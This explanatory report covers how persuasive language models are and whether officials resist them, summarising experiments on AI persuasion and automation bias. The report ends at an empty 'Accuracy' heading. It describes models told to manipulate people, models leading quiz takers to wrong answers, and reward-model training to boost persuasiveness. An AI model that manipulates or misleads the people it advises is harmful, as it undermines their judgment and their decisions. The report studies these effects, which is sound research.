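# How Persuasive Language Models Are, and Whether Expert Officials Resist Them

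## What does it mean for an AI to persuade someone, and how is it measured?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce text in reply to text. In recent years researchers have run experiments to test whether that text can change what people believe and choose, and in many of them it has. Most of the participants were members of the public. Governments have given the same models to military officers, intelligence analysts and civil servants, but researchers know far less about how these people respond.

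In an invented example, a desk officer in a foreign ministry has until noon to tell her minister whether a neighbour's troop build-up is an exercise or the start of an attack. She thinks it is an exercise and puts the chance of an attack at 20 percent. She asks a language model for an assessment, and the reply puts the chance at 60 percent. She objects that the same units train in the same place every autumn. The next reply concedes this but adds that this year the units have brought field hospitals and blood supplies, which exercises seldom need. She raises her estimate to 45 percent. With half an hour left, she asks the model to draft the memo. The draft refers to "offensive preparations" where she would have written "a larger exercise than usual". She keeps that phrase, along with the draft's closing advice to evacuate embassy families, which she had not considered.

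The model's output changed her memo in three ways. She read its arguments, weighed them and changed her estimate, and she could say afterwards which one had persuaded her. Its suggested wording gave no reasons, but it changed what the minister would read and perhaps what she herself would think of the build-up a week later. Its recommendation changed the action she proposed, and she could accept it while still believing that an attack was unlikely. Researchers need a different test for each kind of influence, because a person may resist one and give way to another.

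Parts of the case are already routine in the United States. In December 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, opened GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff access to commercial language models. It passed one million users within two months, according to the department's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. Harper (2026) reported in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used it by September 2026. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary, estimated that half a million of them used it nearly every day, and said that the department would extend the leading models to its secret and top secret networks.

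Much of this use is probably mundane. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites a person familiar with uses at OpenAI, who said that most military work is unclassified and consists of routine documents in personnel, logistics and contracting. User counts do not distinguish people who ask for a judgment from those who want a form filled in.

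The CIA's plans more closely resemble the desk officer's situation. In April 2026 the agency's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that AI "coworkers" would not do analysts' thinking for them but would "help draft key judgments", according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Key judgments are the short conclusions at the start of an intelligence assessment, and often the only part a busy reader reads. Ellis added that in 2025 the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reported that no human took part in writing it. Ellis's assurance holds only if analysts can let AI do the drafting and still do the thinking themselves, which experiments on the wording route can test.

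### Persuasion, manipulation and reliance

Persuasion means changing someone's belief, attitude or choice through communication, whether the content is true or false. Manipulation influences people by deceiving them or bypassing their reasoning, rather than by giving them reasons they can inspect.

Writers disagree about how persuasion relates to manipulation. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which offers reasons that the listener can examine and reject, from manipulation, which skips that step. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, treat manipulation as one kind of persuasion. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, uses "persuasion" even more broadly, to include deception, capturing attention and building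 relationships. The broader usage suits the evidence better, because a changed answer on a questionnaire looks the same however it came about. Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" for this reason, although they explicitly instructed the model to use manipulative techniques in one condition of their experiments.

It is harder to say where manipulation begins, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the boundary as contentious. If the field hospitals exist and the officer can look them up, the model has given her a reason. If the model made them up, she now holds a false belief, but deception is usually defined as causing a false belief deliberately, which fits a model's error poorly. If the hospitals exist but the reply left out that the same units also brought them last year, every sentence in it is true, but the officer is still worse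 informed than she thinks.

Akbulut and colleagues tested a condition similar to this last one, in which they gave the model a covert goal but told it not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant. By their account, rational persuasion requires transparent goals, so even a completely accurate conversation in this condition would not qualify. They also counted how often the model used manipulative techniques. The count did not consistently predict how much participants were swayed, so it is a poor substitute for measuring the effect on them directly.

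Research on automation supplies the terms for the recommendation route. An AI adviser is a language model or other algorithm whose recommendation, analysis or draft a person uses when making a decision. Automation bias means following an automated recommendation when it is wrong, or failing to act because the system gave no alert. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) calls the first an error of commission and the second an error of omission. If the build-up is only an exercise and the ministry evacuates the families because the officer followed the draft's recommendation, she has made an error of commission. She makes an error of omission if her ministry's system for flagging unusual troop movements flags nothing one night, so she skips the overnight reports and misses a real attack.

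Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, in which people reject an algorithm's recommendation when the recommendation is right or the algorithm is known to be more reliable. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own wrong judgment instead.

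Calibrated reliance lies between these faults. It means following advice more when it is likely to be right and less when it is likely to be wrong. Good advice should change people's minds, including when it comes from an AI. If the field hospitals are real, the officer who stays at 20 percent has probably made the worse judgment.

How much someone's answers move toward an adviser's does not by itself show whether they relied on the adviser well. Suppose an official working alone gets 60 of 100 questions right, her AI adviser gets 80 right, and their mistakes are unrelated. If she takes the adviser's answer in exactly the 80 cases where it is correct, she will get those 80 right and 60 percent of the other 20, or 12, for a total of 92. If she instead takes its answer in 80 cases picked at random, she will get 64 of those right and 12 of the other 20, for a total of 76. She follows the adviser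 equally often in both cases, but in the second she would do better to follow it every time and get 80.

Calibration may also get harder as advisers improve, because a run of good answers gives people little reason to keep checking. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with a system that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

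### The standard experiment

To measure persuasion by argument, researchers ask participants to rate their attitude on an issue, usually from 0 to 100, then randomly assign them to a treatment or control group. The treatment group talks with a model instructed to argue for a position. In the most careful designs, the control group also talks with a model, but about a neutral topic such as cooking or pets (an "active control"). Everyone then rates their attitude again.

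The persuasive effect is the difference in average attitude between people exposed to persuasion and a control group. Suppose both groups are asked whether the government should spend more on civil defence, and both start at an average of 50. Afterwards the control group averages 51 and the treated group 61. The treated group rose by 11 points, but the control group's rise shows that 1 of those points would have come anyway, so the persuasive effect is 61 − 51 = 10 points. This invented figure is realistic, since Simon reports an average effect of around 10 points in a study of more than 42,000 participants in the UK.

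The one-point shift in the control group can have many causes. People seldom give exactly the same answer twice, and some try to give the answer they think the researchers want. An active control also accounts for the effect of chatting with a fluent machine for ten minutes, which might make people more agreeable whatever the subject. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, politics, stubbornness and everything else, including traits nobody measured. The groups may still start a point or two apart by chance, so analysts usually adjust for each person's first answer.

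The meaning of a persuasion result depends on the control group. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, and their control group read static information cards that favoured one side. The gap between the groups therefore measures how much more a conversation persuades people than slanted reading does, which is a harder test than comparing it with a chat about pets. Readers who compare effects across study designs can easily mistake a difference in controls for a difference in models.

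One safeguard that helps readers decide how far to trust a figure is preregistration, in which researchers file their hypotheses, sample size and method of analysis before they see the data. This matters because a team that measures 20 unrelated outcomes, none of which the model affects, has a 64 percent chance that at least one will pass the usual 5 percent test for statistical significance. Preregistration lets readers see which outcome the team committed to in advance, although the team can still measure all 20.

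The other safeguard is the 95 percent confidence interval, which shows how much an estimate could vary because of chance differences in who took part. If researchers repeated a study many times and computed an interval each time, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true effect. In the civil defence example, if each group has 500 people and answers within a group have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 25 points, the standard error of the difference is √(25²/500 + 25²/500), or about 1.6 points. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the 10-point estimate, from about 7 to 13. With 50 people in each group, it would run from about 0 to 20, so the model's true effect could plausibly be negligible or very large. Studies of officials are prone to this problem because officials are few, busy and hard to recruit. Even a narrow interval applies only to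 people like those in the sample, so a precise estimate for the British public may not hold for other groups.

An average also doesn't show how the change is spread across people. An average shift of ten points can mean that everyone moved by ten, or that one person in five moved by fifty and the rest didn't move. People also may not act on the attitudes they state. Akbulut and colleagues tried to get closer to measuring behavior by following the attitude question with two tasks, one asking for a commitment in principle and one for a commitment of money. Experiments on advice instead measure the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first estimate toward the advice, as a share of the distance between the two.

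### Officials, and two hypotheses about them

Officials are the politicians, civil servants, military officers and intelligence analysts who make or prepare state decisions. The definition includes people who prepare decisions because a desk officer with no power to decide still determines much of what her minister will decide. Researchers often have to study similar people instead, such as cadets or former officials.

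One hypothesis is that experience and training protect officials. They know their subject, so they are more likely to notice a false claim about it. Many have learned formal methods for weighing evidence, and colleagues review their work. Kahn and colleagues add that future army officers have a strong reason to learn when these systems fail, because they can expect to use them where lives depend on the result.

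The rival hypothesis, which Kahn and colleagues also set out, is that trust and time pressure make officials more vulnerable. Commanders who must decide faster may delegate to a system even when they know it makes errors. Officers who are keenly aware of their own limits may rely too much on a machine presented as accurate, and the average officer may not know enough about AI to see where it is likely to fail. The hypothesis extends easily to civilians. An analyst with six memos due has little time to check a plausible draft, and may assume that her employer tested the tool before giving it to her.

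Officials' stated views of AI give some reason to think they would resist its persuasion and some reason to think they would not. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 national security practitioners between April and July 2026. Of these, 87 percent had served in the US government, and most used AI tools at least several times a week. More than nine in ten had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, so they were probably warier of AI than most of their colleagues. In their written answers they widely agreed that current models are error-prone and should support expert judgment without replacing it, a view that might protect them from being persuaded. But the military risk they ranked highest was that AI would speed up decisions beyond human command, and 39 percent put the gradual ceding of agency to AI among their top three threats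 to national security. Doubts expressed in a questionnaire are also weak evidence of how the same person would treat an AI draft late at night.

The two hypotheses predict different behaviour. If training protects officials, they should reject wrong advice more often than the public does and accept right advice at least as often. If trust and haste make them more vulnerable, they should accept wrong advice more often, especially when time is short. An experiment has to include both right and wrong advice to tell these apart, because an official who distrusted every machine would look resistant in a study where the machine was always wrong. Kahn and colleagues ran a test of this kind with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy.

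## Do language models out-argue human persuaders?

Officials deal every day with colleagues, lobbyists and foreign diplomats who want to change their minds. This gives them practice in resisting persuasion, but that practice may not be enough against a language model that argues better than these people do. In head-to-head experiments, machines were at first slightly less persuasive than expert humans, and later about as persuasive as ordinary people. By 2026 they were clearly more persuasive than champion debaters and professional fundraisers, at least in typed conversation.

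### From IBM's debater to GPT-4

IBM built Project Debater to debate people several years before ChatGPT. In 2019 it faced Harish Natarajan, a finalist at the 2016 world debating championships, at a showcase in San Francisco. The motion, according to ZME Science, was "We should subsidize preschool", and each side opened with a four-minute speech. IBM's researchers also had human audiences judge the system on 80 topics. In Scientific American's *AI Can Now Debate with Humans and Sometimes Convince Them, Too*, Noam Slonim of IBM said that it was "still somewhat inferior on average" to expert debaters. These judgments don't measure persuasion directly, because an audience can admire a speech without changing its mind.

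In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) measured how live debates changed people's opinions. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they recruited 900 people in the United States and had each debate either another participant or OpenAI's GPT-4. In a one-minute screening stage, participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with a proposition, such as that students should have to wear school uniforms. They then learned which side they had to defend, regardless of their own view. They had four minutes to open, three to rebut and three to conclude, and afterwards they rated the proposition again. In half of the conditions, the opponent saw the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. When GPT-4 received these details, the researchers instructed it to use them to make its arguments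 more convincing.

Participants had 81 percent higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent after debating GPT-4 with the personal data than after debating a human without it (95 percent confidence interval 26 to 161 percent). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so the chance itself rose by less than 81 percent. For example, if 40 in 100 people agree more with a human opponent after the debate, the odds are 40/60, or 0.67. Raising those odds by 81 percent gives 1.21, which means about 55 people in 100. Salvi and colleagues also report that, leaving out ties, GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than a human 64 percent of the time.

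Without personal data, GPT-4's odds were 22 percent higher than a human's, but the interval ran from 16 percent lower to 77 percent higher. Human debaters who received the data did slightly worse than those who did not, but this difference could also be due to chance. The paper originally concluded that personal data had made GPT-4 more persuasive. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, withdrew that conclusion after finding a calculation error. The difference between GPT-4 with and without the data was no longer statistically significant (P = 0.07). The experiment therefore supports the claim that GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than people, but it doesn't show whether the data was the reason.

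The human debaters were also weak competition. Having to defend a side tends to harden people's views, and in every condition except GPT-4 with personal data, participants moved on average toward the side they had just argued for. Human debaters therefore failed, on average, to bring their opponents closer to their own position. Salvi and colleagues paid participants a flat €2.50, so nobody earned more by arguing well. GPT-4 was at a disadvantage too, because its instructions limited it to one or two sentences per stage and its human opponents wrote more.

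### Paying the persuaders

In the first experiment of *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), 888 people took a quiz of ten two-choice questions on trivia, illusions and future events, and earned money for right answers. A fifth of them worked alone, and the rest chatted with either a human persuader or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The 354 human persuaders earned money when a quiz taker chose the answer they were pushing. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI, and might or might not be helpful.

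They chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5 percent of the time, against 59.9 percent for human persuaders. Claude's lead was larger when it was arguing for something false:

| Quiz takers' partner | Followed when arguing for the right answer | Followed when arguing for the wrong answer | Quiz takers' accuracy, right answer argued | Quiz takers' accuracy, wrong answer argued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
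| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89% | 46% | 82% | 55% |
| Paid human | 85% | 35% | 78% | 62% |

People working alone got 70 percent right. The two kinds of question came up about equally often, so people paired with Claude averaged roughly 69 percent. They gained nothing overall from the more persuasive partner. The quiz resembles the desk officer's problem more than a debate on school uniforms does, because her forecast of an attack will also turn out right or wrong.

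Claude's advantage shrank as the quiz went on. It began about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders and lost about one point with each further question, while the humans held steady. The decline came from the questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. In an exploratory analysis, Liu and colleagues looked at quiz takers who had stayed at least 80 percent confident of the right answer while Claude argued against it. They followed Claude 73 percent of the time before that point and 61 percent afterwards. The same experience with a human persuader made no such difference. Officials who use the same tool every day might also learn to discount it, but Claude misled people half the time in this quiz, and officials would seldom meet an adviser that does so.

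A second experiment, with the Chinese model DeepSeek v3, replicated only part of this. Liu and colleagues compared DeepSeek with the human persuaders from the first experiment, on the question types both experiments used. DeepSeek did about as well as people overall and when arguing for right answers. It did better only when arguing for wrong answers, which quiz takers accepted 35 percent of the time from DeepSeek and 28 percent of the time from humans. Even Claude's clear win came against people who put in little effort or had little time. They typed an average of 14 words per question, compared with 70 for Claude.

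### An average of no difference

*A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, December 2025) pooled seven studies that compared models with people, including the two just described. The studies had 17,422 participants and yielded 12 estimates of the difference in persuasiveness between models and people. To put the estimates on one scale, each was divided by the standard deviation of the outcome and corrected for small samples, which gives a measure called Hedges' g. The average g was 0.02 in the models' favour, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points on a 100-point scale, a g of 0.02 is half a point.

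The 12 estimates differed by much more than chance would explain, so their average doesn't show that models and people are equally persuasive. Hölbling and colleagues put the heterogeneity (I²) at 76 percent, which means that about three quarters of the variation between the estimates reflects real differences between the studies. Models did better in some settings and people did better in others, so the average is a poor guide to any particular setting, especially a new one. Seven of the estimates came from single written messages with no conversation, and five came from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which were already old when the paper appeared.

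It is less clear which differences matter. Hölbling and colleagues tested the model, the format and the subject one at a time, and none explained a statistically significant share of the variation between studies. Together, the three explained 82 percent of it, and live conversation favoured the models by about half a standard deviation. But the combined analysis estimates six quantities from 12 data points, and the researchers warn that it may fit noise. It also ranks GPT-3 as more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to believe.

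Few of the early experiments used experts, but in *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) had 4,955 Americans read short messages written by either GPT-4 or professional political consultants. The messages covered vaccine mandates, rigged elections and deportations. GPT-4's messages shifted readers two to three points further on average. GPT-4 was more persuasive on arguments associated with the American right, such as the case for deportations, but about equal to the consultants on the opposing arguments.

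Formal debates have produced closer or more mixed results. *This House Debates AI* describes 100 six-turn debates between Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, and 20 experienced debaters. Five independent raters scored each debate. The model won 51.2 percent of the debates and ranked sixth out of 21 by average score. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, compared nine model set-ups with 13 computer science undergraduates using two scoring methods. Crowd workers who read excerpts ranked all nine models above every student. Software that tracked each side's claims, concessions and retractions produced a different ranking, in which the students were competitive. The software relied on GPT-4o to classify the moves, so its scores are open to dispute, but the result suggests that readers can find text persuasive even when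 it doesn't win the argument on logic. Neither score measures whether the opponent changed their mind.

### Champions, canvassers and £1,000 prizes

The largest comparison gave human persuaders far better conditions than earlier studies had. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four preregistered experiments with 6,923 listeners and 18,978 conversations. In the three experiments that measured attitudes, listeners rated one of ten British policy positions from 0 to 100, then chatted with a human persuader, a model or, in the control group, a model that kept to a neutral subject. The persuasive conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. Nobody told the listeners whether their partner was human. The persuading models, which included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were instructed to persuade by providing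 information.

The researchers recruited four groups of human persuaders. The random laypeople were a representative sample of British online workers. The tournament winners came from a four-round, three-week contest in which 1,154 such workers tried to persuade real listeners, and the researchers invited the top tenth. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policy positions by vote, and every other group argued the same ones. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had done a median of about 10,000 conversations.

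The tournament winners and debaters earned a bonus on every conversation. It would have reached £15 if they had matched the AI, but it averaged £8 to £10.

| Persuaders | Number | Hourly pay and top prize | Preparation | Effect against control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12; £10 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | £24; £1,000 | Four days' notice, 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
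| Elite debaters | 56 | £30; £1,000 | Three weeks' notice, 8 hours' paid research, 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140; £1,000 | A week's notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | £30; £1,000 | As above, plus 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among the human persuaders, the tournament winners did better than the laypeople they came from, and the debaters did better still. But by these estimates, the models led the champions by more than the champions led ordinary people. The confidence intervals on the AI's lead extend about 1.5 points either way, so none comes near zero. The lead held on all ten issues. Among listeners who began by opposing the position, 48 percent of those who talked with an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 percent for the groups of human persuaders.

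An average could hide a few exceptional persuaders, so Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each persuader's effect. The largest was 9.9 points, for a coached debater, four points below the AI's. Individual estimates are rough because the laypeople held only about eight conversations each and the debaters about 18, so the method pulls extreme estimates toward the group's average. Without that adjustment, 3 of the 318 estimates exceeded the AI's by a nominally significant margin, compared with about 16 expected by chance.

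The coaching study tested whether debaters could catch up with the AI by training with it. Forty-three of the debaters came back for two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them argue with the AI, read its instructions and reread their own transcripts, which showed how far each conversation had moved the listener. At any point in a transcript, they could also see what the AI would have written in their place. They then tried again on the same issues, writing longer messages with more factual claims. They were one point more persuasive than before, a gain that could be due to chance. The AI's lead narrowed from 6.0 points to 4.1. (The 6.0 is the debaters' earlier gap measured within their own experiment; the 4.6 in the table comes from an analysis that pools all three experiments.) Debaters who trained against an AI for months instead of eight hours might do better, but these debaters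 already had an average of nearly nine years of competitive experience and a strong financial reason to improve.

### Asking for money

Changes in stated attitude don't always lead to action, so the fourth experiment asked listeners for money. Hackenburg and colleagues worked with AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023, and recruited 18 of its canvassers at £140 an hour. Each of 2,888 listeners talked with a canvasser, Claude Opus 4.6 or, in the control group, a model that discussed an unrelated subject. They could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. The researchers told Claude to give concrete facts about what individual donations achieve.

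The canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per listener over the control group, and Claude raised them by 21.3 pence. Slightly more people gave after talking with Claude, and those who gave donated more. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the AI as more than three times as effective. That ratio is less certain than the difference, because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence has a narrower interval, from 11.3 to 18.1 pence.

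This is better evidence than a questionnaire because the money was real, but people give away a small windfall more easily than their savings. Hackenburg and colleagues say the effect may differ for larger donations or for votes. Nobody in the experiment had to justify giving away 40 pence, whereas an official who changes a recommendation may have to defend it later to a superior or a committee.

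### What the experiments leave out

All of these contests took place in text, which suits a language model better than a canvasser. People may persuade better in person, where they can use their voice, facial expressions and status. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that this would change much, and cite studies in which video gave political messages only a small advantage over text. Their platform also slowed the human persuaders down. To keep out AI-written text, it blocked copying and pasting, so persuaders could not paste in a prepared brief as a real lobbyist can. They also could not type while they waited for a reply.

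The persuaders and listeners were also strangers. Ministers get much of their advice from people they have known for years, and a model that beats a stranger may not beat a trusted private secretary. The experiments included no experienced negotiators or politicians. Linch reserves a tier called "peak human level" for figures such as Henry Kissinger and Zhou Enlai in diplomacy. Such people can also offer concessions and make threats, which have no role in a chat about British policy.

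The listeners were volunteers, paid about £12 an hour to listen for a quarter of an hour. None of the studies recruited officials. The AI's lead was somewhat smaller among people who already knew more about the issue, and most of its effect had faded when the researchers followed up months later. Listeners also didn't know whether they were talking to a machine, whereas an official who opens GenAI.mil does. That may matter less than one would expect, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

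### Why the near-ties and the 2026 result agree

The experiments of 2023 to 2025 and those of 2026 need not contradict each other, because they compared AI with humans under different conditions. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, notes that results in the meta-analysis varied with the model, the subject and whether there was a conversation, and that the newest studies put frontier models into live conversation. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence that these features explain the variation comes from the same overfitted analysis of 12 estimates.

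Small samples explain part of the discrepancy. Salvi and colleagues had 150 debates in each of their four main conditions, while Hackenburg and colleagues had about 1,000 conversations with each group of human persuaders. Salvi and colleagues found no clear difference between people and GPT-4 without personal data, but the interval reached 77 percent higher odds for GPT-4, nearly as large as its lead with the data. The result therefore doesn't show that the two were equally persuasive.

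When GPT-4 had personal data, Salvi and colleagues found a lead about as large as the 8.2 points by which the 2026 models beat random laypeople. In a simpler analysis, they put that lead at 0.36 on the five-point scale, or 9 percent of the four points the scale spans. The comparison is rough, because people defending a side are harder to move than people who are only listening.

The limit of one or two sentences per stage probably held GPT-4 back too. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted their models to the debaters' message length and typing speed, the models lost their lead over the coached debaters. A model that can write no more than its opponent should do about as well as a good human, and Salvi and colleagues found a near-tie for GPT-4 without personal data. Hackenburg and colleagues' result is stronger evidence than any comparison between studies, because they changed only how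 much the AI could write and how fast, whereas the studies differ in models, topics, pay and format.

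## What makes a model's arguments work?

The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues limited its output, which suggests that its advantage came from how much it said, but other explanations are possible. Larger models might argue better because they are more capable in general. Developers might train models to be persuasive, deliberately or not. A model might use better rhetorical techniques or fit its arguments to the person, and listeners might behave differently when they think they face a machine. The explanation matters to governments because the remedy depends on it. An official can keep personal details from an AI adviser, but she can hardly refuse its facts, because she uses it to get them.

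### Size, training and prompts

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested most of these explanations at once in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025). Across three experiments, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them of one of 707 political positions. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. The researchers varied the model, its training, its instructions and the information it had about the listener to estimate how much each change added to its persuasiveness.

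| Change | Effect before the change (points) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o, March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 8.6 | 3.5 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of several drafts, open models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of several drafts, commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| Imitating successful conversations, open models | 7.3 | 0.3 (not significant) |
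| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Information about the listener | 8.5 | 0.4 |

Larger models were more persuasive, but only reliably among those the researchers had trained for conversation themselves, all in the same way. Among commercial models, which companies refine by methods they don't publish, the researchers found no clear relationship between size and persuasiveness. The two versions of GPT-4o were probably the same size, yet the difference in their persuasiveness was larger than the gain the researchers predict from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

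Persuasion training took two forms. The first trained models to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment, and it made no clear difference. The second used a reward model, a separate model trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would move the listener. At each turn the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the listener saw the one with the highest score. The widely quoted gain of 51 percent from persuasion training is a maximum. The reward model raised persuasiveness by about a third on average for open models and by about 6 percent for commercial models, perhaps because the commercial models' drafts were too alike to leave much choice. Still, it made a Llama model with only 8 billion parameters at least as persuasive as the August 2024 GPT-4o. Someone with modest equipment could therefore build an equally persuasive model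 without going through a large company's safeguards.

The researchers also randomly assigned the models one of eight sets of instructions. The most effective was to supply facts and evidence, which made the models 27 percent more persuasive than the instruction "Be as persuasive as you can" alone. Two techniques well regarded among human campaigners did worse than that basic instruction: moral reframing, which recasts an issue in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic questions about the listener's experience. These techniques may still work when humans use them, because people may not believe that a machine is sympathetic.

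### Knowing the listener

People feared personalised persuasion before chatbots existed, and early work with language models seemed to support that fear. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) found that people rated AI-written political messages as more persuasive when the messages matched their ideology. But people can rate a message as persuasive because they already agree with it. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) measured attitude change instead and found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

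Hackenburg and colleagues used a far larger sample, which let them detect a small effect of personalization. They told some models the listener's initial rating and the reasons for it, and trained others on that information plus nine demographic and political details. The average gain was 0.4 points, and no personalization method in any experiment added more than one point. This fits the correction by Salvi and colleagues, who withdrew their claim that personal data had made GPT-4 more persuasive.

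These tests measure only the effect of giving the model information about the listener in advance. A model without that information still responds to each objection, so every conversation is personalised to some degree. In the *Science* study, a 200-word message from GPT-4.5 moved readers by 6.9 points, and a conversation with it moved people by 3.6 points more. This personalisation may be part of the reason, though Argyle and colleagues had found no clear benefit from interaction in their smaller experiments. None of these researchers tested an assistant with access to years of an official's emails, which would give it much more information about her than nine facts.

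### Counting claims

The instruction to use facts worked best, so Hackenburg and colleagues measured claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation, accurate or not. They used GPT-4o to identify 466,769 claims in about 91,000 conversations, and professional fact-checkers validated its work. Across the eight sets of instructions, each additional claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. The March 2025 GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts and fewer than 10 otherwise. The reward model also led the open models to make more claims, though nobody had told it to favour facts. Across all conditions, claim density accounted for 44 percent of the variation in persuasive effect, and for 75 percent among commercial models.

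GPT-4 also wrote more than human persuaders in a smaller comparison on lifestyle choices such as going vegan, with eight sentences for every two from a human, according to UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025). But it also named specific vegan brands, used longer words and agreed with people more often, and any of these might have helped it persuade them.

The speed test of 2026 came closer to isolating quantity. Without restrictions, the AI replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while the elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore delayed the restricted AI's replies by about 92 seconds and aimed for an average of 51 words. Models follow length instructions only loosely, so the researchers adjusted the target every day to bring the overall average back to 51. The replies ended up averaging 55 words.

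Under these limits, the AI made about 12 claims per conversation, down from about 37. Its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero (confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). Conversations ran for about as many turns as before, so the unrestricted AI's advantage did not come from keeping people talking. Listeners rated the restricted AI about 12 points lower on a 100-point scale for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned from it. Their ratings for enjoyment and feeling understood fell by about half as much.

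The restriction changed more than the number of claims. Listeners had a minute and a half between messages to think of objections, and they rated the restricted AI 7.5 points more human-like. Either change might have made them harder to persuade.

The debaters' claim counts also fit poorly with a theory based purely on quantity. Coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation, a 54 percent increase, which implies a rise from about three claims to between four and five. The restricted AI made more than twice as many claims but was no more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues statistically adjusted for the number of claims, humans came out 0.9 points behind AI with the restricted AI excluded and 1.4 points ahead with it included. Both differences could be due to chance. So claim density can account for most of the AI's lead, but good debaters may persuade more with each claim.

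### What a correlation across 13 conditions can show

Hackenburg and colleagues also compared 13 conditions from their first two experiments, four with groups of human persuaders and nine with versions of the AI. They plotted each condition's average persuasive effect against its average number of claims, using a logarithmic scale for claims, on which going from 3 to 6 counts as much as going from 20 to 40. The number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect between conditions. The pattern was about as strong among the human groups alone and among the AI versions alone, which is some evidence that making more claims helps both humans and AI persuade.

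However, the 89 percent figure describes averages. Each point combines hundreds of conversations or more, which removes nearly all the variation between listeners. Claim density could predict the ranking of the 13 conditions almost perfectly and still barely help predict whether a particular official will change her mind.

Thirteen is also a small sample, and the human groups supply only four points. Even if claims and persuasion were unrelated, four points would line up this well by chance about 6 percent of the time.

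The researchers also did not assign the number of claims at random. Debaters make more claims than laypeople, but they probably also choose better ones, and a more capable model may write both more claims and clearer sentences. Hackenburg and colleagues checked one rival explanation, length, and found that the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words. The speed test is better evidence of cause because people were randomly assigned to talk with the restricted AI, although it changed several things at once.

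Even if more claims do cause more persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues list three ways it could happen, and their data can't show which are at work. Each claim might add a little. A longer list might be more likely to include an argument that convinces a particular listener. Or people might take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong. The desk officer in the foreign ministry would have good reason to change her estimate if the model's tenth point were the field hospitals and she had overlooked them, but much less reason if she were impressed by the number of points.

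### Accuracy

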